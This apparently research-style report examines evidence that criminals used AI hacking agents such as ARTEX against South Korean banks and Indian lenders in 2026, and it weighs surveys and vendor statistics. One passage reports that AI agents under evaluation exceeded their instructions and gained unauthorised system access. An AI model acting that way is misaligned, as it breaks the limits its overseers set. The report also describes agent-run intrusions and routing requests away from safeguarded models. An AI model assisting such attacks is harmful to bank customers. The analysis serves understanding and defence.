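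Google reported in September that attackers were increasingly using agents to steal logins and extort victims, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026). The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker whose agents collected thousands of logins in under six hours. Thousands more stolen logins would not necessarily lead to more theft, by Florêncio and Herley's reasoning.

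### Ordinary offenders

Company records and exposed servers reveal criminals who already use AI. Criminal forums, where offenders trade advice and services, can also show what other offenders think of it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* searched a large collection of forum posts for terms such as "Claude", "GPT" and "vibe coding" (having a model write software from a plain description). It examined how much interest there was in AI tools, whether people were adopting them and whether their experiments worked. The forums covered everything from account theft and romance scams to cheating in video games.

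This gives a broader view of everyday crime than a list of notable attacks, but it has gaps. A keyword search can miss people who use AI without talking about it. The researchers also assumed forum users would start a new thread for a new subject, so they may have missed discussion inside long-running threads. Organised groups are unlikely to discuss a profitable method in front of competitors.

In July 2026, researchers told Axios for *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* that restricted access, high costs and little reason to change tactics had kept many criminals from adopting AI. The lack of a reason to change fits the argument that simple fraud already pays well enough. All three barriers were starting to weaken as open-weight models improved and underground markets began selling altered models and AI hacking services. Hackers were also becoming more comfortable using AI within their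 existing routines, which is a smaller change than handing a whole attack to an agent.

Advertisements show that sellers expect buyers, but they are a poor guide to how well these products work. Sophos, a security firm that follows criminal forums, found one seller offering an AI tool for card fraud, hacking and malware, and another promising to use machine learning to pick out the valuable parts of stolen data. Anthropic investigated one group that offered cut-price access to Claude. The group sent customers' requests to a different model, and the software those customers had installed stole their Anthropic logins for resale.

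## The 2026 breaches of South Korean banks

In the autumn of 2026, someone broke into systems at several South Korean banks within days of each other and copied the personal data of tens of thousands of customers. The banks confirmed the breaches, and investigators found the attacker's records of AI use on publicly accessible servers. By contrast, many reports of agents attacking financial firms rely on a single security company's account.

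### The breaches and the data

The first breaches came to light on 30 September, according to Smalley. Park (2026), in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*, lists seven firms that had reported leaks by 5 October. They were three of the country's largest commercial banks (Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana), Busan Bank, two smaller lenders (Yegaram Savings Bank and Welcome Savings Bank) and the finance company Hyundai Capital. Two more large banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, found signs of attempted break-ins but no leaks.

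Two of the seven firms account for almost all the people affected. Yegaram reported about 40,000 and Shinhan about 25,000, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). KB Kookmin reported 119 and Hana 89. If the total was 67,000 to 68,000, the other three firms had about 2,000 to 3,000 combined.

At Shinhan the attacker obtained names, phone numbers, annual incomes, loan limits and, in some cases, national identity numbers and borrowing histories. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), which summarises coverage by the security news site BleepingComputer, describes the data in KB Kookmin's small leak as credit card information. But the chair of the Financial Services Commission, South Korea's financial regulator, saw no indication that any firm had leaked data directly usable for unauthorised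 payments. Both accounts could be right if the leak concerned customers' cards but left out the full numbers.

The attacker got in through systems at the edge of the banks' networks. One was a service where loan brokers check the progress of applications, and another helped employees work from their phones. Lee quotes Hwang Suk-jin of Dongguk University, who thinks the damage stayed limited because the attacker went through these weaker supporting networks and not the core systems. The number of people affected was small by Korean standards. A breach at the streaming service Tving in June affected nearly 40 million users, and one at the retailer Coupang in 2025 affected 33 million.

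Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana had together spent nearly 124 billion won ($92 million) on information security the year before. That spending may be why their core systems held, so the breaches do not show that it was wasted. Agents did get through the systems in the Zero Energy range, but the breaches do not show that an agent could have got through these banks' core systems.

### Why the totals differ

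The government responded quickly. President Lee Jae Myung ordered an investigation on 4 October. Police opened a formal case with 28 investigators on 6 October and had expanded the team to 43 by 9 October, according to Jhoo (2026), in *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists*. Several bodies soon published their own counts. Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, cites one by Reuters, and Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, gives figures from the police.

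| Date | Source | Firms | People affected | Internet addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October | Park | 7 with leaks | More than 67,000 | Not given |
| 6 October | Smalley | At least 7 with leaks | At least 68,000 | 33 |
| 8 October | Stanciuc, citing Reuters | At least 9 targeted | Not given | Not given |
| 8 October | Lee | At least 5 lenders affected | Not given | 28 |
| 9 October | Jhoo | 7 with leaks | Not given | Not given |

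The counts of firms are mostly compatible. Reuters probably reached nine by adding the seven firms with leaks to the two with failed attempts. The list of five leaves out Welcome Savings Bank and Hyundai Capital. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* gives the largest totals. Its count of firms may be more recent or include more failed attempts, and its count of records may exceed the number of people affected, since one person can appear in several records.

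Financial authorities reported 33 internet addresses and police reported 28, but the two may have used different tests for linking an address to the attacks. Neither number shows how many attackers there were. The regulator traced the addresses to at least 12 countries, and police found that the attacker had used most of the addresses to hide the real source of the traffic. The American security firm CrowdStrike linked all the attacks it studied to a single address.

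### How investigators inferred the use of AI

The speed of the attacks first raised suspicions that AI was involved. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, told Lee that human hackers would need weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. But speed is weak evidence of AI, because ordinary scanning software can also probe many firms at once, and the attacker seems to have tried passwords from earlier leaks, a technique criminals automated long before language models existed.

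Investigators then found a trace of ARTEX, a set of AI agents for penetration testing, on a server they believed the attacker had used. The trace was a Chinese phrase in the title of a web page. It suggests that someone had installed ARTEX on the server, but it doesn't show what they did with it. At that stage neither Shinhan nor the authorities had confirmed that ARTEX played a part in the bank's breach. ARTEX was written by a Chinese developer who goes by the name Autumn-27, and it was open-source, so anyone could download and change it. The user connects it to a language model of their choice, and the agents look for vulnerabilities, adjust to what they find and move on to the next target.

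CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October, provided much better evidence. The address common to all the attacks belonged to a machine running ARTEX. An open folder on the same machine held a file of instructions in Chinese telling a language model how to do penetration testing. The file mentioned a second server, in Hong Kong, which CrowdStrike considers the attacker's main base. Open folders on that server contained ARTEX settings and histories of the attacker's Claude Code sessions.

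The targets in these records overlapped with the banks already named in the news, and BleepingComputer considered this overlap enough to link the records to the breaches with high confidence. CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker had used ARTEX mainly to find vulnerabilities and break into particular services. CrowdStrike sells security products, but the banks' own announcements support what it reported about the victims.

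It is less certain that agents were involved in every breach. CrowdStrike had not confirmed how many organisations this attacker reached, so a different attacker could have carried out one or two of the seven.

### Claude Code without Claude

The session records don't reliably show whether Anthropic's model did any of the hacking, although several headlines named Claude. Claude Code is only the software around a model. Anthropic built it for Claude, but users can set it to send requests to another company's model.

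According to the passage of the CrowdStrike report that Bot Mutiny reproduces, ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a Chinese model. Some of the attacker's Claude Code sessions used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, or the American model Grok 4.6. BleepingComputer does not specify which model answered in the other sessions. When news stories describe the attacker "asking Claude" for something, the reply may therefore have come from a different model.

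If Claude wasn't answering the attacker's requests, Anthropic's safeguards never applied and the company has no record of the requests. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, in which case DeepSeek may have seen only the reseller's account. Investigators therefore depend on the files the attacker happened to leave open.

The Korean breaches relied mainly on a cheap model. They fell short of the full attack that the BIS economists priced at $50 to $100 with DeepSeek, but they suggest that a criminal does not need the strongest American models to steal customer data from a large bank.

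### How much the attacker did

According to the records, a person installed ARTEX, chose the models, wrote the instructions and later asked for help selling the data. CrowdStrike described the agents as working "alongside traditional offensive capabilities", so at least part of the operation used ordinary hacking methods.

News coverage of the findings does not establish how often the attacker approved or corrected the agents' actions, or whether an agent picked any of the banks. Lim, speaking as an outside expert, said AI agents can choose to attack partner companies' servers instead of a bank's main systems, but an agent doing this would be choosing how to reach a bank rather than which bank to attack. A person probably chose the targets, since they were concentrated among one country's financial firms. The breaches are best described as an agent-run attack, although some may have been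 only AI-assisted.

President Lee said that AI now lets people without specialist skills hack easily. The Korean attacker could be an example, because they left incriminating files on open servers and apparently didn't know where to sell the data. But exposed files are not a reliable sign of a beginner. Later in October, CrowdStrike recovered records in much the same way from a Chinese-linked espionage group that was also using ARTEX. The Korean attacker also asked for a security researcher's résumé, which would fit someone trained in the field.

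That résumé is the main clue to the attacker's identity. The user said they were 26, lived in Guangdong province and had a degree from a university there. Earlier, they had entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make them 19. CrowdStrike thinks the details probably belong to the attacker but cannot firmly link them. Reuters called a phone number from the report, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) is a more confident headline than CrowdStrike's own, which refers to an "unknown threat actor".

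As of 8 October, nobody had publicly named a suspect, and police were still considering both an individual and an organised group. The Chinese instructions are reasonable evidence that the attacker speaks Chinese. The use of ARTEX is weaker evidence of this because people anywhere could download it.

Attackers in such cases usually go unidentified. Korean financial firms have reported 18 suspected attacks from overseas since 2024, and 16 remain unsolved, according to The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026). Ransomware gangs, which have to contact their victims to get paid, carried out the other two.

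### Motive and money

CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker and financially motivated. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike as basing this confidence on the use of a Chinese tool and Chinese-language prompts, which support the claim about language but not the one about motive. The evidence for a financial motive is that the attacker asked about marketplaces for stolen Korean data and about Telegram groups that sell it.

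According to Bot Mutiny's summary, BleepingComputer reported that the records showed no specific plan to make money from the data. This is not independent evidence against a financial motive, because BleepingComputer was describing the same files and mentioned the same request for Telegram groups. The two accounts are consistent if the attacker stole the data first and only then looked for a buyer. An established criminal group would be more likely to have a buyer already, or to demand a ransom from the banks.

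Hwang of Dongguk University suggested another possibility, that the breaches were a first test of the banks' weaknesses before larger attacks. Nothing in the reported session records directly supports this, but it would also explain the lack of a plan to sell.

No public account of the case describes a payment from a customer's account, a ransom or a completed sale of the data. The attacker reached systems that held loan information, not systems that send money. No agent is known to have tried to set up a payment, so the case does not show whether banks can stop one.

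Customers could still lose money. On 6 October the regulator warned them to watch for phishing and loan scams. Any such losses would be hard to trace to these breaches because phone numbers are easy to obtain after leaks the size of Coupang's. A scam call to a Shinhan customer would suggest a connection only if the caller knew details of the customer's loan.

### The claim to be the first

Smalley called the breaches "the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector", without citing a source. Taken literally, the claim is probably wrong, because Trend Micro's Latin American cases go back to late 2025 and the agents in CloudSEK's case were attacking cryptocurrency exchanges by July 2026. Straiker found CyberCartel's database six days before the Korean breaches came to light, although its findings did not become public until October.

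The answer depends partly on whether cryptocurrency firms and payment companies count, since excluding them leaves fewer earlier cases to consider. Attacks in which AI only helped a person don't contradict the claim. For example, the Korean security firm Genians found that the North Korean group Kimsuky had baited victims with documents about finance, which Genians believes a language model wrote.

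South Korea may be the first country where several large commercial banks confirmed breaches and investigators also recovered an AI agent's records naming some of the same banks. That makes it one of the best-documented cases, though not necessarily the earliest.

### ARTEX after the breaches

On 9 October, The Straits Times reported in *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) that Autumn-27 had withdrawn the public version of ARTEX and would no longer support it. The developer said the software was meant for security testing. Other people had already made their own versions, including some in English and Korean, and these stayed online.

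The withdrawal had little visible effect. From 17 October, eight days later, CrowdStrike observed a group it calls Vapor Panda using ARTEX for espionage. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group paired ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. A single ARTEX controller directed attacks at organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The group's full list contained more than 200 targets, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026).

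Vapor Panda gained deep access to the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East. Part of the campaign targeted 19 American organisations, some of them financial. CrowdStrike is the only source for these findings, which no government or victim has confirmed. It has not connected the group to the Korean breaches. Since two such different attackers used ARTEX, the tool's presence reveals little about an attacker's identity or motive.

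### Answers to the four questions

The breaches show that agents can help someone get into the outer systems of large, well-funded banks, but not that agents could do so without direction or reach the systems that hold and move money.

Judging by the recovered records, criminals do use autonomous AI hacking agents. These records are harder to dismiss than the speed of the attacks or a trace of software on a server. The attacker may have been more interested in breaking in than in making money.

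AI agents probably did much of the search for weaknesses and some of the break-ins, but a person set up the tools and very likely chose the targets.

There is no sign that the attacker took money. The attacker had data on thousands of people but was still asking where to sell it, which fits the argument that cashing out is harder than breaking in. But this is weak evidence about criminals in general, because it comes from a single attacker who may have been new to selling data.

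## Unauthorised payments at Indian financial firms in 2026

The attacker in South Korea stole customer data and was still looking for a buyer. In India that autumn, thieves took money directly from accounts at banks, lenders and payment companies. Six publicly known thefts total about $5.2 million. Two government bodies blame AI agents for a wave of such attacks, but they have published little of their evidence, and neither has publicly linked any of the six thefts to an agent.

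### The warnings from October to December

CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, is part of the electronics and IT ministry and advises organisations on responding to cyberattacks. The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C) is part of the home ministry and deals with cybercrime, including tracing stolen money.

Many of their warnings concern application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one company's software send instructions to another's. When a lender approves a loan, its software can use an API to tell its bank to pay the borrower. A thief who can send instructions through the same API can make the bank pay someone else.

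CERT-In issued its first warning on 9 October. It said hackers were stealing credentials for these channels and moving money out of lenders' own systems, possibly with AI-assisted tools, according to VCCircle's *RBI tightens cyber checks on lenders after spate of hacks* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

By early November CERT-In was more confident. Its update to the October warning described an escalating campaign, which it calls Crafty Falcon, and said the attackers were using publicly available AI platforms. According to the news agency IANS (*CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate*, 2026), break-ins were still succeeding, even at some firms that had made repairs after the earlier warnings. In several cases the attackers had returned to a firm that had not fully fixed its weaknesses.

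The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) gives the name Crafty Falcon to a group and lists four penetration-testing tools the group used. One was ARTEX, the free tool also used in South Korea, but this does not show that the attackers in the two countries are connected. A campaign's name also does not establish that a single group was behind it, because several thieves using the same free tools against the same kind of lender could look much alike to investigators.

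I4C issued its own advisory the same week. According to Free Press Journal's *I4C, CERT-In Warn Banks And Fintech Firms Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks*, I4C said that AI agents were helping to carry out the attacks and that investigators were finding "multi-crore" unauthorised transactions in individual cases. A crore is ten million rupees, or about $105,000 at the rate used in UZA's *Hindistonda yirik kiber firibgarlik holati aniqlandi* (2026), which converts 78 million rupees to about $822,300. "Multi-crore" therefore means at least about $210,000 per case. I4C did not give the number of cases or a total.

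Ranjan reports that I4C and CERT-In issued the advisory jointly. The two agencies may have been working from the same investigations, so the advisory may not be independent confirmation of CERT-In's findings.

On 20 November, CERT-In warned about a different way of stealing. Attackers had altered business records or approvals, and the victims' ordinary payment processes had then sent out the money. It did not name the victims, say how much they lost or attribute the thefts to any group.

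In December, The New Indian Express' *AI agents raise alarm over country’s banking security* (2026) carried a further warning, from I4C, that attackers "may be able to" start large volumes of unauthorised transactions within seconds. But the fastest theft with published timings took 94 minutes for 57 transfers.

### One campaign or two

CERT-In has not said that the November warnings describe a single campaign in which Crafty Falcon's agents broke into firms, changed their records and paid themselves. Its advisory of 20 November distinguished the altered records from direct attacks on payment APIs, the subject of the October warning. The same thieves could have changed their methods after lenders began protecting their APIs, but nothing CERT-In has published shows that they did.

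The details in the advisory do not show that AI-assisted attacks led to the unauthorised payments, although The Hacker News presents the payments that way in both its headline and its article. The advisory's findings about AI agents came from separate investigations. The sectors The Hacker News lists for those findings are enterprise, technology, government, academia and research, which do not include finance, although "enterprise" could cover some financial firms. CERT-In may still believe that AI-assisted attacks led to the payments, particularly after what it said about Crafty Falcon two weeks earlier.

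CERT-In has also disclosed break-ins unrelated to theft, in which AI agents under research and evaluation exceeded their instructions and gained unauthorised access to computer systems. Traces of an agent on a company's network are therefore not enough to show that a criminal was there, let alone that the agent made a payment.

News coverage has also mixed different kinds of incident. The IANS report on Crafty Falcon ends by naming three lenders that had suffered cyberattacks: State Bank of India, AU Small Finance Bank and Spandana Sphoorty. Only Spandana reported stolen money. State Bank of India was investigating the exposure of 3,897 customers' records, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SBI Reports Cyberattack, 3,897 Customer Records Exposed on Dark Web* (2026). AU was looking into a possible leak from an outside software platform after a hacker group claimed to have broken in, according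 to IANS's *AU Small Finance Bank probes alleged data leak* (2026). CERT-In has not publicly attributed any of the three incidents to Crafty Falcon.

### The known losses

Company filings and police complaints provide the figures that the agencies left out. *Navi Mumbai Cyber Fraud* (Assainar) covers the earliest of the six thefts, at VK Venture, which provides cash withdrawals and other payment services through about 500,000 retailers. VCCircle cites a police complaint about two lenders in Mumbai. Central Bank of India, a commercial bank despite its name, lost money from the account it uses to settle payments with other banks (Apraj, *Central Bank Of India Reports ₹13.96 Crore Fraud Involving RBI Settlement Account*).

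The other three thefts took place in November. Business Standard's *Spandana Sphoorty reports ₹7.8 crore cyber fraud involving 82 accounts* (2026) is based on a regulatory filing by Spandana, a microlender. Apraj's *Cyber Fraudsters Hack Fintech Firm’s Network, Divert ₹5.23 Crore* reports that the lender Niyogin Fintech went to the police. The last victim was a payments bank, which Assainar does not name in a second article headed *Navi Mumbai Cyber Fraud*.

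| Date in 2026 | Victim | Money sent out | Transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 October | VK Venture | ₹1.98 crore ($209,000) | 57 |
| 8–9 October | Two Mumbai lenders | About $2 million | More than 700 |
| 15–17 October | Central Bank of India | ₹13.96 crore ($1.5 million) | 187 |
| 1 November | Spandana Sphoorty | ₹7.8 crore ($822,000) | Not given (82 accounts) |
| 9 and 12 November | Niyogin Fintech | ₹5.23 crore ($551,000) | 21 |
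| 10–15 November | Unnamed payments bank | ₹1.56 crore ($165,000) | 523 |

These sums are the amounts taken from the victims' accounts before any recovery. The list is probably incomplete, because firms that are not listed on a stock exchange may not disclose thefts, and newspapers hear mainly about cases that reach the police. The total is closer to a minimum for thefts of this type than to an estimate of what AI agents have stolen. Neither the victims nor the police blame AI in the published accounts of the six cases.

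Most of the victims were smaller firms, which thieves also prefer in the ESRB's scenario. A person familiar with the regulator's thinking told Reuters that hackers see smaller lenders, non-bank lenders and their suppliers as "softer targets".

That person was one of three who described private meetings between banks and the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank. The RBI had asked banks to look for weaknesses in the APIs that connect them to lenders, prove that they were following existing rules and explain how they were preparing for AI-related risks. The RBI did not immediately respond to Reuters. The meetings show that it is worried about AI, but it has not said publicly that agents carried out any of these thefts.

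Niyogin's loss looks much like the thefts in CERT-In's advisory of 20 November. According to the company's complaint, the 21 false payments sat among about 300 others on its bank's website, and an employee entered the approval code without checking them properly. But Niyogin did not discover the theft until 25 November, five days after the advisory came out, so it is very unlikely to have been one of the incidents behind it. The false payments also arrived through an API, so the case combines the two patterns that CERT-In described.

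### From days to hours

The most specific claim about automation comes from CERT-In, which said agents had cut the time between break-in and "final impact" from days to a few hours in a financially motivated campaign against Indian organisations. The Hacker News does not identify the campaign, though the motive and country fit Crafty Falcon.

If the claim is right, it matters a great deal to a lender that reviews its payments once a day. An intruder who gets from the first break-in to the payment system in three hours, rather than three days, may be gone before the next review. Faster attacks also make weekends more useful to thieves, and CERT-In said that attackers were increasingly choosing weekends and holidays. The known cases fit that pattern only loosely. Spandana lost its money on a Sunday, but the two Mumbai lenders lost theirs on a Thursday and a Friday.

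CERT-In has not published the timings behind the claim, so it is unclear how many break-ins it measured, whether "a few hours" is typical or the fastest case, and which earlier attacks took days. The speed could also have explanations other than AI. The attackers had returned to some firms they had already broken into, and a second break-in should be quicker. Thieves who had stolen from one lender would also find it easier to navigate the systems of another that used similar software.

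CERT-In also said that several agents had worked in parallel, for hours to days at a time. This fits with thefts that take only a few hours if the agents spent the rest of the time looking for a way in or worked on several firms at once. CERT-In described the finding as "consistent with the documented multi-agent capability of these tools", which leaves some doubt about how much investigators saw on victims' networks and how much they inferred from what the tools can do.

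The payments were not fast enough to show that AI agents were involved. VK Venture's 57 transfers in 94 minutes come to about one every 100 seconds, a pace that one person with a prepared list could nearly match. Central Bank of India had six transfers on the first day, 88 on the second and 93 on the third. A simple program with no AI in it could have sent all of them in minutes. Agents may still have been used earlier, to reach the payment system, but the transfers cannot be used to check I4C's reference to "machine speed".

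In several of the cases, slow detection also mattered more than the speed of the theft. Niyogin noticed the problem 13 days after the last false payment, and the payments bank's fraud team raised the alarm on the fifth day of a six-day theft. A thief working by hand would have had plenty of time at either firm. VK Venture may be a counterexample. Its staff noticed on the morning of 2 October that retailers' daily payments were not going through, but it is unclear from the published account whether the theft was under way then or had happened the day before.

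### How the agencies know that AI was involved

CERT-In may have good evidence. As the national response team, it can ask victims for records that no newspaper or security firm has seen, and it became more certain between October and November, which suggests that it learned something in that time. But it has released only its conclusions. No one has published a forensic report on any of the thefts, with the attacker's files, a timeline of a break-in or an account of which steps an agent performed.

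An outsider can confirm that money went missing in India but cannot test the claim that an agent helped to take it. In the Korean case, other researchers could compare the attacker's own records with the banks' announcements.

The advisories are also vague about what the agents did. CERT-In said the AI platforms were capable of writing attack programs, adapting them to the victim's systems and carrying out large parts of an attack with minimal human intervention. The attackers may have relied on them for everything up to the payment, or only to search for weaknesses.

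I4C said that thieves delete records after the payments to hinder investigators, so even a thorough inquiry may not establish whether a person or an agent made the payments. Central Bank of India found no entries matching the 187 transfers in its branch records, digital banking systems or core banking system. Investigators learned of partial traces of only ten, in the database logs of the messaging system that carries payment instructions, and the identifiers in those traces did not match the bank's own. Someone may have erased the rest, or the instructions may never have passed through the bank's own systems. Either way, little evidence remains of who or what sent them.

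It is reasonable to disclose so little in public, since police are still investigating and a detailed account of a successful theft could help other thieves. But an agency that warns banks about a threat also has reason to emphasise what is new about it, and victims may find an AI attack less embarrassing than an unpatched server. I4C said the attackers got in through unpatched software and badly configured systems, which criminals were exploiting long before they had AI agents.

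### Receiving and moving the money

The clearest evidence of human work is the accounts that received the money. An agent may be able to send money to 82 accounts, but somebody has to have them ready first. Unless the thieves used false identity documents or took over other people's accounts, they had to recruit money mules.

Police in the state of Maharashtra have arrested one account holder, a 49-year-old man from Mumbai, according to Apraj in *Maharashtra Cyber Arrests 49-Year-Old Mumbai Man In ₹13.96 Crore RTGS Fraud*. Investigators allege that ₹2.1 crore ($221,000) of the money from Central Bank of India, about 15% of the total, reached his account, and that some of it was then passed on, some withdrawn and some exchanged for USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. The arrest shows how police can trace a theft through the people who receive the money, but it does not establish who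 broke in. The public reports on the six thefts do not mention a trial or a conviction.

The payments bank's case shows the money's route most clearly. Thieves moved about ₹1.74 crore ($183,000) from 215 customers to 322 other accounts at the same bank, then sent ₹1.56 crore to accounts elsewhere. The bank froze the remaining ₹18 lakh ($19,000) and refunded its customers, so it bore the loss. It stopped only about 10% of the money, while banks blocked or recovered about 80% in the five American thefts that Florêncio and Herley described.

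That comparison is unfair in one respect, because the American figure includes money that banks recovered later. Spandana has asked its bank to reverse the payments and freeze the accounts that received them, but as of its filing on 2 November it had announced no recoveries. The other banks that received money in these cases may also have frozen some of it. Without those figures, nobody outside the investigations can tell what share the thieves kept, and the argument about cashing out depends on that share.

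The thieves who stole from Spandana sent an average of about $10,000 to each of 82 accounts, close to what most of the mules Florêncio and Herley described handled, but they had all 82 accounts available on one day. Either mule accounts are easier to get in India now than they were in the United States around 2010, or the thieves had spent a long time collecting them. An established criminal organisation could build up that many accounts more easily than a beginner with a new AI tool.

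Instant payments may also have weakened the bottleneck. The two Mumbai lenders lost their $2 million through more than 700 instant transfers, and I4C named an instant payment service as one way mules moved money on. If money can pass through several accounts within minutes, a bank has to stop it before it leaves.

### Agents and theft in the Indian cases

These cases are more direct evidence of financial theft than the Korean breaches because the thieves took money, not data they would have had to find a use for. Victims can also measure lost money more easily than the harm from copied data, and a listed company has to report the loss. The Indian evidence is clearest in showing that thieves repeatedly took money, in amounts from about $165,000 upwards, though it is unknown how much they kept.

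Criminals in India probably use hacking agents. CERT-In and I4C both say they do, and the same kind of free software appears in well-documented cases elsewhere. But the claim rests on official summaries from two bodies that work together, and it applies to the wave of attacks as a whole. This evidence doesn't establish that the $5.2 million, or any particular part of it, was stolen using AI.

It is even harder to say how much of an attack ran without a person. The phrase "minimal human intervention" would suggest an agent-run attack if it described the whole break-in, but CERT-In has not shown who chose the victims, decided when to strike or sent the payments. People supplied the accounts and probably handled much of the cash and cryptocurrency afterwards, and none of the evidence points to a fully autonomous theft.

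The Indian cases provide the least evidence on whether agents can break into financial firms on their own. The attackers used known kinds of weakness, often at smaller firms, and no published record distinguishes what an agent did from what its user did.

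## What surveys and loss figures can and cannot show

Individual cases cannot show how common AI-run attacks on financial firms are. Surveys and national statistics cover many more victims, but few of these figures measure the use of AI agents, and none measures how much money agents have stolen. Even so, security companies often cite them as evidence that such attacks are surging.

### Two surveys of security staff

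In June 2026 the security company TrendAI surveyed 46 chief information security officers at financial firms. News reports usually say its main finding was that 89% of institutions saw more AI-enabled attacks than the year before. TrendAI's *Modern Bank Heists 2026* (2026) instead reports an "89% year-over-year increase in AI-enabled attacks", which would mean 189 attacks for every 100 a year earlier. The news version is probably right, because 41 out of 46 is 89%, and a host of The CyberWire's *What do AI-driven ‘bank heist’ attacks mean for defenders?* (2026) also described the figure as a share of respondents while interviewing the survey's author, Tom Kellermann. Irish Tech News puts the sample at 48, but no whole number out of 48 rounds to 89%.

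The sample is so small that even if TrendAI had picked the 46 at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 95%. TrendAI's summary gives neither the selection method nor the wording of the question. The survey also counts a bank that saw two more attacks the same as one that saw two thousand more.

The survey's other widely quoted figure, 41%, has been reported less accurately. TrendAI gives it as the share of firms that had suffered destructive attacks, in which an intruder sets out to damage systems. TechCentral.ie's *TrendAI report reveals threat landscape for financial sector* (2026) presents it as the share that had suffered at least one breach. TrendAI's figure would not count a firm that lost only data, so the share with any kind of breach could be much higher. TrendAI also does not link the destructive attacks to AI.

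Deep Instinct, which sells AI tools for preventing cyberattacks, surveyed 500 security experts at companies with at least 1,000 employees in April 2025. According to Axios' *Financial sector most susceptible to AI-powered cyberattacks*, 45% of financial firms had faced an AI-powered attack in the previous 12 months, compared with 38% in other industries. The article doesn't give the exact question or the number of respondents who worked in finance. Even if half did, the split that would make the comparison most precise, chance alone would produce a gap of seven points or more about one time in nine.

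The same survey found a larger gap for deepfakes, meaning convincing fake video or audio of a real person. In finance, 55% reported a rise in deepfake attacks, compared with 43% elsewhere, a difference much less likely to be due to chance. Respondents are also more likely to be right about deepfakes. If a finance director appears on a video call to order a payment and later denies having been there, the bank knows the video was fake. A well-written phishing email or a fast break-in does not prove that AI was used, and neither company has described a test that respondents had to apply before calling an attack AI-enabled.

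Both surveys come from companies that sell protection against the threat they measured. The respondents may also have had an interest in the results, since 54% of the security chiefs TrendAI surveyed had received no budget increase. Their answers could still be accurate, but these interests are a reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions.

The two surveys asked different questions, one whether firms had faced an attack and the other whether attacks had increased, so their figures of 45% and 89% do not show a doubling in a year. The consulting firm BCG (2026) surveyed 302 security chiefs in March 2026 and also reported 89%, but for the share that had experienced AI-enabled attacks. About 35% reported a significant operational or financial impact. BCG's categories included targeted deception and fraud as well as malware and help with exploiting vulnerabilities, so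 a convincing scam email could be enough for a firm to be counted as attacked.

### What CrowdStrike counted

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) uses the company's own records of attacks instead of a survey. It reports that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025. It counts attacks by groups known to use AI, whether or not AI played a part in each one. In the headline of its press release, CrowdStrike (2026) made the stronger claim that "AI-enabled attacks" had surged.

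A count like this can rise without anyone attacking more often. Suppose ten groups each carry out ten attacks a year. If CrowdStrike knows that five of them use AI in the first year and nine in the second, its count rises from 50 to 90, an increase of 80%. CrowdStrike reports that most groups that adopted AI attacked more, so the relabelling of existing groups as AI users probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But it gives no matching figure for groups that did not adopt AI, which might also have attacked more.

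CrowdStrike's examples are mostly AI-assisted attacks. They include North Koreans who invent job applicants, criminals who run scripts written by a model, and others who use AI to translate their scams. A Russian espionage group came closer to automation with malware that used a language model to help find and collect documents. CrowdStrike does not describe any of these as a break-in carried out mostly by an AI agent.

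CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes is for breakout time, the time a criminal takes to move from the first compromised machine to another in the same organisation. The company describes this as a 65% increase in speed since 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The average covers all industries and can only include intruders who reached a second machine.

AI may have made some of these intruders faster, but CrowdStrike has not published a separate average for those who used it. Stolen logins may also have made them faster, since an intruder with a valid login may not need an exploit to enter the next machine. In 2025, 82% of the company's detections involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020.

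CrowdStrike (2026) reported in May that "hands-on-keyboard" intrusions at financial firms had risen by 43% in two years. The term normally refers to break-ins in which a person works inside the network, typing commands and reacting to the results. An agent does much the same, so the count may include some agents, but the increase is not evidence that agents caused it. The group behind the most intrusions got in by deceiving people over the phone and then sold the access to ransomware gangs.

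A security vendor's customers are not a random sample of companies. They can afford the product, and some probably bought it after an attack. The small lenders that lost money in India may be quite different. A vendor's counts also rise when it gains customers or gets better at detecting intruders. CrowdStrike's count rose 43% over two years, or about 20% a year. If its number of financial customers grew at the same pace, the average customer was no more likely to suffer an intrusion. Its announcement does not give a rate per customer.

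CrowdStrike also counted 423 financial organisations named on websites where extortionists list their victims, 27% more than the year before. The count is not limited to CrowdStrike's customers, so it is more representative in that respect. However, it relies on criminals' own claims and probably misses victims who paid quickly.

### Deception and break-ins in the loss figures

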